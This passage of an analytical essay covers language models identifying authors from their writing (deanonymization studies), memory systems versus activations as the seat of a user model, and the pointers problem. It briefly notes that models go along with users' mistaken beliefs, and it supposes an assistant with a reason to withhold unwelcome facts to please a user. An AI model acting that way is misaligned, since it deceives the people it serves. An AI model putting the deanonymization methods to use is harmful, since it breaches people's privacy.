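These reports come from people who publish a lot and chose to write about a striking result. Desai and colleagues measured the ability more systematically. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Their largest set was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

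Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 49%, Gemini 4 Argon at 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol at 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5%. When asked to give the username behind recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right 31% of the time.

The averages conceal large differences between writers:

| Writer | Texts that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
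| Reddit user with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction author with no profile on Goodreads, a book review site | 4% |
| Fiction author with 1,000–10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |
| ICML reviewer whose name the model rated unfamiliar | 0% |
| ICML reviewer whose name it rated most familiar | 76% |

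The last two rows come from a separate test in which the researchers gave the model only a name and asked it to rate how familiar the person was. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its successes better than the users' actual activity did, probably because the models have seen these people's other writing in training. More reasoning helped mostly with accounts that were slightly familiar to a model. It did little for unfamiliar ones, which Fable 5.2 named only at maximum effort, and then only 8% of the time.

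Some of this could come from knowledge of who works on what. For 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named an author 12% of the time when given only five keywords and asked who worked on the topic, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text and asked to name the author. The full text has more facts and more style, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. When another model rewrote Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%, which suggests that facts and style both contribute.

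The ability also varies with the model version. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that a later Claude did worse than Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples, most of them the commenter's own. If a provider relied on this ability, an update could leave the model unable to recognize some users.

### Comparing a text with others

A model can identify a person without having seen their writing in training if it can search for other texts by or about them. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each person. It identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. In a harder test on partly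 redacted interviews, it identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could verify.

They also ran a version without web search that compares an anonymous profile with a fixed pool of candidates. A model extracts facts, interests and writing habits from someone's posts, software finds the most similar candidates, and a model then chooses one or declines. When matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, this method found 45% of the true matches, and 99% of its guesses were correct. An older method found 0.1%. When matching people across Reddit's film forums, the new method found only 2.8% at the same accuracy.

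Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to identify than most. Every person in the main tests also had a true match in the pool, which an attacker or provider couldn't assume.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) relies more on style. Its agent combines measurements of a news article's style with a language model's judgment, and it worked especially well when it could also use a database.

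### Could writing replace the login?

Recognition from training data is close to useless for identifying someone across conversations if they have never published anything. The network might have learned about a famous novelist's books, but it wouldn't have a record of what she told the assistant on Monday, and she couldn't correct what it had learned about her. Inferred traits can also be used for private users, but they describe a type of person rather than a particular individual.

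A provider could in principle compare a new message with the old chats it has stored and load the record of the user whose writing fits best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention doing this in their descriptions of memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If one of them did, the persistent handle would still be a record stored outside the network, but the provider would find it by the user's writing instead of her login.

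Recognizing users by their writing would be less reliable than having them log in. A request for a dinner plan may be ten words long, and Fable 5.2 named the author of only 14% of stories with fewer than 500 words. Searching among millions of users would also produce many near matches.

On a shared account there might be only two candidates, which makes the comparison much easier. But errors would still matter if one person did most of the typing. Suppose that a son writes one message in ten on his mother's account, and that the software recognizes 70% of his messages and mistakes 5% of hers for his. When it switches to his record, the chance that he is really the one typing is

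$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.61$$

With these invented numbers, about four in ten switches would give the mother her son's record. Separate accounts, which the user on OpenAI's forum was asking for, would be more reliable.

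## Whether the user model that matters is in the activations or in the memory system

When a stored note about a user's diet leads an assistant to plan a meatless dinner, both the note and the activations the network computes from it affect the reply, so both belong to the user model in the broad sense. But anyone who wants to inspect or correct the user model still has to know whether to look in the stored notes, the activations, or both.

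### Three answers

The best argument for the activations is that a stored note does nothing until the network reads it. "The user is vegetarian" leaves open whether she eats fish, minds gelatin, or wants to hear about her diet when she asks about wine. The network settles those questions when it computes the reply. Let $m$ be the note, $q$ her request, $h$ all the activations that the network computes from them, and $y$ the next word. Then

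$$p(y \mid h, m, q) = p(y \mid h)$$

Someone who knew the activations completely could predict the next word just as well without the note.

But this argument would also imply that the middle layers don't matter, because the activations in the last layer already fix the probabilities of the next word. Yet the middle layers are where researchers have read and steered user models. In any chain of causes, the last one is enough to predict the result, but the system may store the information earlier in the chain.

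One argument for the memory store is that it keeps a note about the user even when she isn't using the assistant and no activations represent her. Anyone who has read the note can predict what the assistant will probably do if she asks for a recipe. The note also lasts, belongs to her account, and can be corrected by her. However, it would have these last three advantages even if the software never loaded it, and then it wouldn't affect any reply.

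The remaining possibility is that the user model is the whole system. The memory store keeps the information and ties it to the user, the network interprets it, and the login and retrieval software connect the two. This view is hard to deny but vague. The reply also depends on the power supply, and nobody would count a power station as part of the user model. The view needs a rule for what belongs in the system, and philosophers of mind have argued about such a rule for almost thirty years.

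### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative that he believed only that the address was in his notebook, because every explanation of his actions would then need an extra clause about the notebook, which they call "one step too many".

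"The Extended Mind" also describes Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto who walks to 51st Street because his notebook lists the museum there. Since the two men's brains and bodies are identical, the difference in their beliefs must come from their notebooks. An assistant serving two different users is in nearly the same situation, because its weights are the same for both and only the memory stores differ.

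Clark and Chalmers don't think that every reference book is part of its reader's mind. They list four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

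An assistant that puts its whole memory store into every prompt meets the first condition better than Otto does, because he doesn't have his notebook in the shower. Claude's original memory did much worse, because it searched old chats only when the user asked it to. In a similar case, Clark and Chalmers think the contents of a person's Filofax count less clearly as his beliefs if he sometimes answers "I don't know" without checking it. They would also hesitate to say that someone has a belief if she could retrieve it only with difficulty and mixed success. The same doubt applies to many memory systems, because they often fail to find the right note.

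Models meet the third condition too well, since they tend to go along with a user's mistaken belief when it is in the store. A better assistant would be less like Otto in this respect. The fourth condition depends on who writes the notes. In 2024, the ChatGPT model that answered the user also wrote the notes, much as Otto writes his own, but an imported list comes from another company's model. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook.

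In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make the main objection, which is that Clark commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy" by concluding that an object is part of someone's thinking because it is connected to that person. A pencil, for example, doesn't do mathematics just because a mathematician uses it to do sums. The objection also applies to an assistant connected to a user's email. If connection were enough, every message in the account would be part of the assistant's user model, including newsletters the user never opened.

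Clark later replied that nobody had claimed any connection was enough. The connection has to make the information available for the right sort of use in solving a problem. By that standard, a note that the software loads whenever the user asks about food is part of the user model, and an unopened newsletter isn't. This gives the whole-system view the rule it needs, but the same sentence could then be part of the user model in one product and not in another.

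Some critics also argue that marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people read them. That contrast is hard to apply here because philosophers also dispute whether a network's activations mean anything by themselves. The network's physical boundary doesn't help much either, since a personal adapter is part of the network while it is loaded, but the rest of the time it is a file on a disk, as inactive as a saved note.

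Chalmers applies a related idea to the assistant itself in a more recent talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory based on a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If so, memory helps determine which assistant a user is talking to, as well as what information about the user it can draw on.

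### Keeping the same person in mind

Even if a notebook can be part of a mind, we still need to explain how an entry in it comes to be about one particular thing. In *Mental Files and Identity*, Recanati argues that a thinker keeps information about an object in a mental file. Which object the file is about depends on the relation through which the thinker gets information, such as seeing the object or hearing other people talk about it, and not on the information itself. A file can therefore be about Cicero even if it contains many mistakes about him.

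Some mental files last only as long as the contact with the person does, like a passer-by's file for "that man" he sees cutting the grass. Others, which Recanati calls encyclopedia entries, collect information from any source and survive when the contact changes. The activations in a session resemble the short-lived kind, and a memory store resembles an encyclopedia entry.

The comparison strengthens the case for what the network infers from her lentils. For Recanati, a file is about someone because of its connection to that person, not because its description fits them. "Probably vegetarian" fits countless people, but while she is typing, the words come from her, so the inference can be about her and can be wrong about her. Its main shortcoming is then that it lasts only until the session ends.

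A thinker can also have two files for one person without realizing it. Suppose someone knows that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well read, but not that they were the same man. She can't conclude that anyone was both bald and well read. An assistant is in a similar position when one user has separate accounts for home and work. Recanati distinguishes linking two files, which lets information pass between them and is easy to undo, from merging them into one, which is riskier. A user who moves her personal ChatGPT workspace into her employer's is taking the riskier option, because she can't undo the merge.

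On Friday, the assistant also has to connect "the user" in the note with "I" in her message. A developer could add a sentence to the prompt saying that both refer to the same person. But the network would then have to connect the words in that sentence with those in the note and the message, and another sentence would only repeat the problem. Recanati uses this regress, which he takes from other philosophers, to argue that thinkers must sometimes just treat two pieces of information as about the same thing. The login gives the assistant a reason to treat the note and the message this way. The network might do so with a shared label, like those Feng and Steinhardt found for names and countries, but they didn't test this for the user.

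Thoughts about the same thing also have to change with time. *Cognitive Dynamics* (Recanati, 2015) gives the example of someone who looks at his watch and thinks "It's 1:00 now", and later has to think of that moment as "then". According to Recanati, the mind converts the old mental file into a new one that carries the content over. ChatGPT's background process does something similar when it rewrites a planned trip to Singapore as a past one.

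Conversion doesn't guarantee that the new file is about the same thing as the old one. Recanati defines a strong and a weak guarantee:

- **Strong:** if either file refers to something, both refer to the same thing.
- **Weak:** if both files refer to something, they refer to the same thing.

He suspects that only the weak one holds over time. If another object replaces the original without the thinker noticing, he thinks the file becomes confused and stops referring to anything. When a father takes over his daughter's laptop mid-chat, the network's representation of "the user" may for a while refer to neither of them.

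The weak guarantee can also fail over a series of steps. Suppose a mother gradually hands her account over to her son. Each week's record continues the one before, but the first is about her and the last is about him. On Recanati's view, the mixed records in between may be about nobody. An account's record therefore works like an encyclopedia entry only while one person uses the account.

In *Mental Filing, Continued…*, Goodman and Gray question whether the theory needs stored files and argue that it should posit a process of filing instead. An assistant's memory system does store records, but their account may be closer to the truth inside the network. Jumle's small experiment suggested that a model looks up the dog's name where the user gave it and doesn't collect facts about the user in one place.

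### Four tests

The three views make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one part of the system and leaves the rest alone.

| What the researcher does | If the user model is in the activations | If it is in the memory store | If it is in the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record during a chat | The chat continues as before | The assistant loses its user model at once | The chat continues, but the next one starts without her |
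| Gives the same record to a different model | A new user model | The same user model | The same facts with different effects |
| Edits the record and keeps the conversation fixed | Replies change only if activations about her do | Replies follow the edit | Replies follow the edit as far as the network uses it |
| Steers the activations and keeps the record fixed | Replies follow the steering | Replies follow the record | Replies follow the steering now and the record next time |

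Deletion is the easiest test and the least informative. If she deletes every copy of the note on Thursday, then on all three views the assistant will have no information about her diet on Friday. This shows that the store is necessary between sessions, but not that it is the user model that matters. Deletion during a chat is more useful, because notes already in the prompt should still affect the replies. Pulipaka and colleagues came close to a deletion test when they left the memories out of the prompt and undue agreement fell. They didn't delete a real user's record from a commercial assistant and compare its later replies with those to a new account. That comparison would also show whether copies of the information elsewhere still had an effect.

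PersistBench already provides a version of the second test. It gave every model the same memories and questions, and irrelevant memories intruded into some models' answers far more often than others'. This is strong evidence against the view that only the memory store matters, even if the choice of items exaggerates the difference between models.

Pulipaka and colleagues counted failures but did not measure what each model assumed about the user. A researcher could measure these assumptions with follow-up questions like those of Choi and colleagues. If two models with the same record agreed about the user almost as often as two runs of one model, the record would account for most of what they assumed. Both models would need exact copies of the record. An import between companies would be unsuitable because the prompt in *Quoting claude.com/import-memory* (Willison, 2026) also includes a request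 for context learned from past conversations, so the list could include things that were never in the store.

Researchers can run the Twin Otto thought experiment as a real one by editing the stored notes. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories at random between items, intrusions fell sharply, so the content of the notes matters and not just their presence. But a changed reply doesn't show whether the user model that matters is in the activations or the store, because an edit to the notes can affect the reply only through the activations. An unchanged reply may be more informative. If a probe detects the edit and the reply stays the same, both the store and the activations contain the fact but the network isn't using it, as happened with the sign-off names. Nobody seems to have run a version of this test that also varies what the user says in the chat.

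For the fourth test, Choi and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues have shown that steering can change a model's replies while the prompt stays the same. Neither team gave the model notes from a memory store. If the prompt contains a note such as "The user is vegetarian", the model can attend to it at every new word, so steering that overrides an inferred diet might not override a stated one.

A researcher could measure the difference by finding the smallest push along the steered direction that puts meat into the plan in each case. Call this $\alpha_0$ when the network has only inferred the user's diet from the lentils, and $\alpha_1$ when a note states it. If the two versions were equally likely to leave out meat before the push, a ratio $\alpha_1/\alpha_0$ well above 1 would suggest that the network keeps using the text of the note. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the steered direction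 captures most of the note's effect.

Changes made by steering a model's activations end with the session. But if the steered model saves a false note that the user enjoys steak, the error stays in the memory system, and the model will read it in later conversations. An experiment limited to one chat would miss this.

### What an assistant should be pointed at

A user model can predict what someone will type next without serving her preferences. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that it is hard even to specify what an AI that serves a person should aim at. He uses an idealized person who has a model of the world with variables $X$ and chooses actions $A$ to get as much expected value as possible:

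$$\max_A\ \mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid do(A)\,]$$

Here $u$ measures how good a state of the world is for her, and $do(A)$ means that she takes those actions. Most of the variables, such as other people's happiness, are latent, meaning that she has to infer them because she can't observe them directly. She wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her, and she may care about people she will never meet.

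A user's values depend on things she often can't check, and she describes those things in terms of her own model of the world. Some of these things may not exist, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the variables in her model. If the AI uses her model, it inherits her mistakes, but if it uses its own, her values may have no clear meaning in it.

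As an example of what can go wrong, Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in its news, so the AI may learn that they prefer worlds where genocides go unreported.

A dinner plan can raise the same difficulty. Suppose she gave up meat so that no animal would be killed for her food, and she loves Parmesan because she doesn't know that its makers use rennet from calves' stomachs. Her memory store might contain two accurate entries, "The user is vegetarian" and "The user loves Parmesan". An assistant that aimed only to follow these entries would give her Parmesan. An assistant that aimed to do whatever the network currently estimates would please her might do the same, and it would have a reason not to mention the rennet. She still wants no calves killed for her food, whatever the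 entries or the estimate contain.

A stored record represents a user incompletely because it holds only what she said at some time, as some process wrote it down, and much of what she cares about never comes up. Adding a record of her choices wouldn't complete it, since choices can't reveal how much she cares about people they never affect. An inference made during a chat can fill some of the gaps, but it draws partly on what similar people want, and a change of phrasing can alter it. With a persistent handle, the assistant can identify whose preferences it should serve, but not what those preferences are about.

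Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a translation between the two models from outside. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist or isn't what they thought, and Demski thinks an AI should learn how they would, on reflection, want to deal with that. It should also use the beliefs they would endorse, because otherwise it could act on beliefs they don't trust. Wentworth accepts that this matters, but thinks there is probably a general method for matching the models, which would return an error when there is no match.

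Another commenter, Richard, argued that an advanced AI will understand English well enough to find the right concepts, which leaves the separate problem of getting it to care about them. This is a good point about assistants built on language models, which already know a lot about vegetarians. Wentworth answered that having the concept somewhere in the AI isn't enough, because the builders also have to direct its training at that concept and not at something that usually accompanies it, such as the user's approval.

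A later review points out that the essay leaves out learning, although people's models of the world change. One comment quotes a study by Reddy, Dragan and Levine that explains some strange choices by assuming that people have false beliefs about what their actions will do. They tested the method in simulation and with 12 participants. Beliefs matter for the Parmesan too, because buying it could mean that she doesn't mind about the calves or that she doesn't know about them, and a list of her purchases can't show which.

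Here the record and the inference are more useful as evidence about her than as targets. The record may contain her stated reason for giving up meat, and she can correct it. The network can add information about cheese and infer that she may not know about the rennet. The assistant could then tell her and ask whether she minds.
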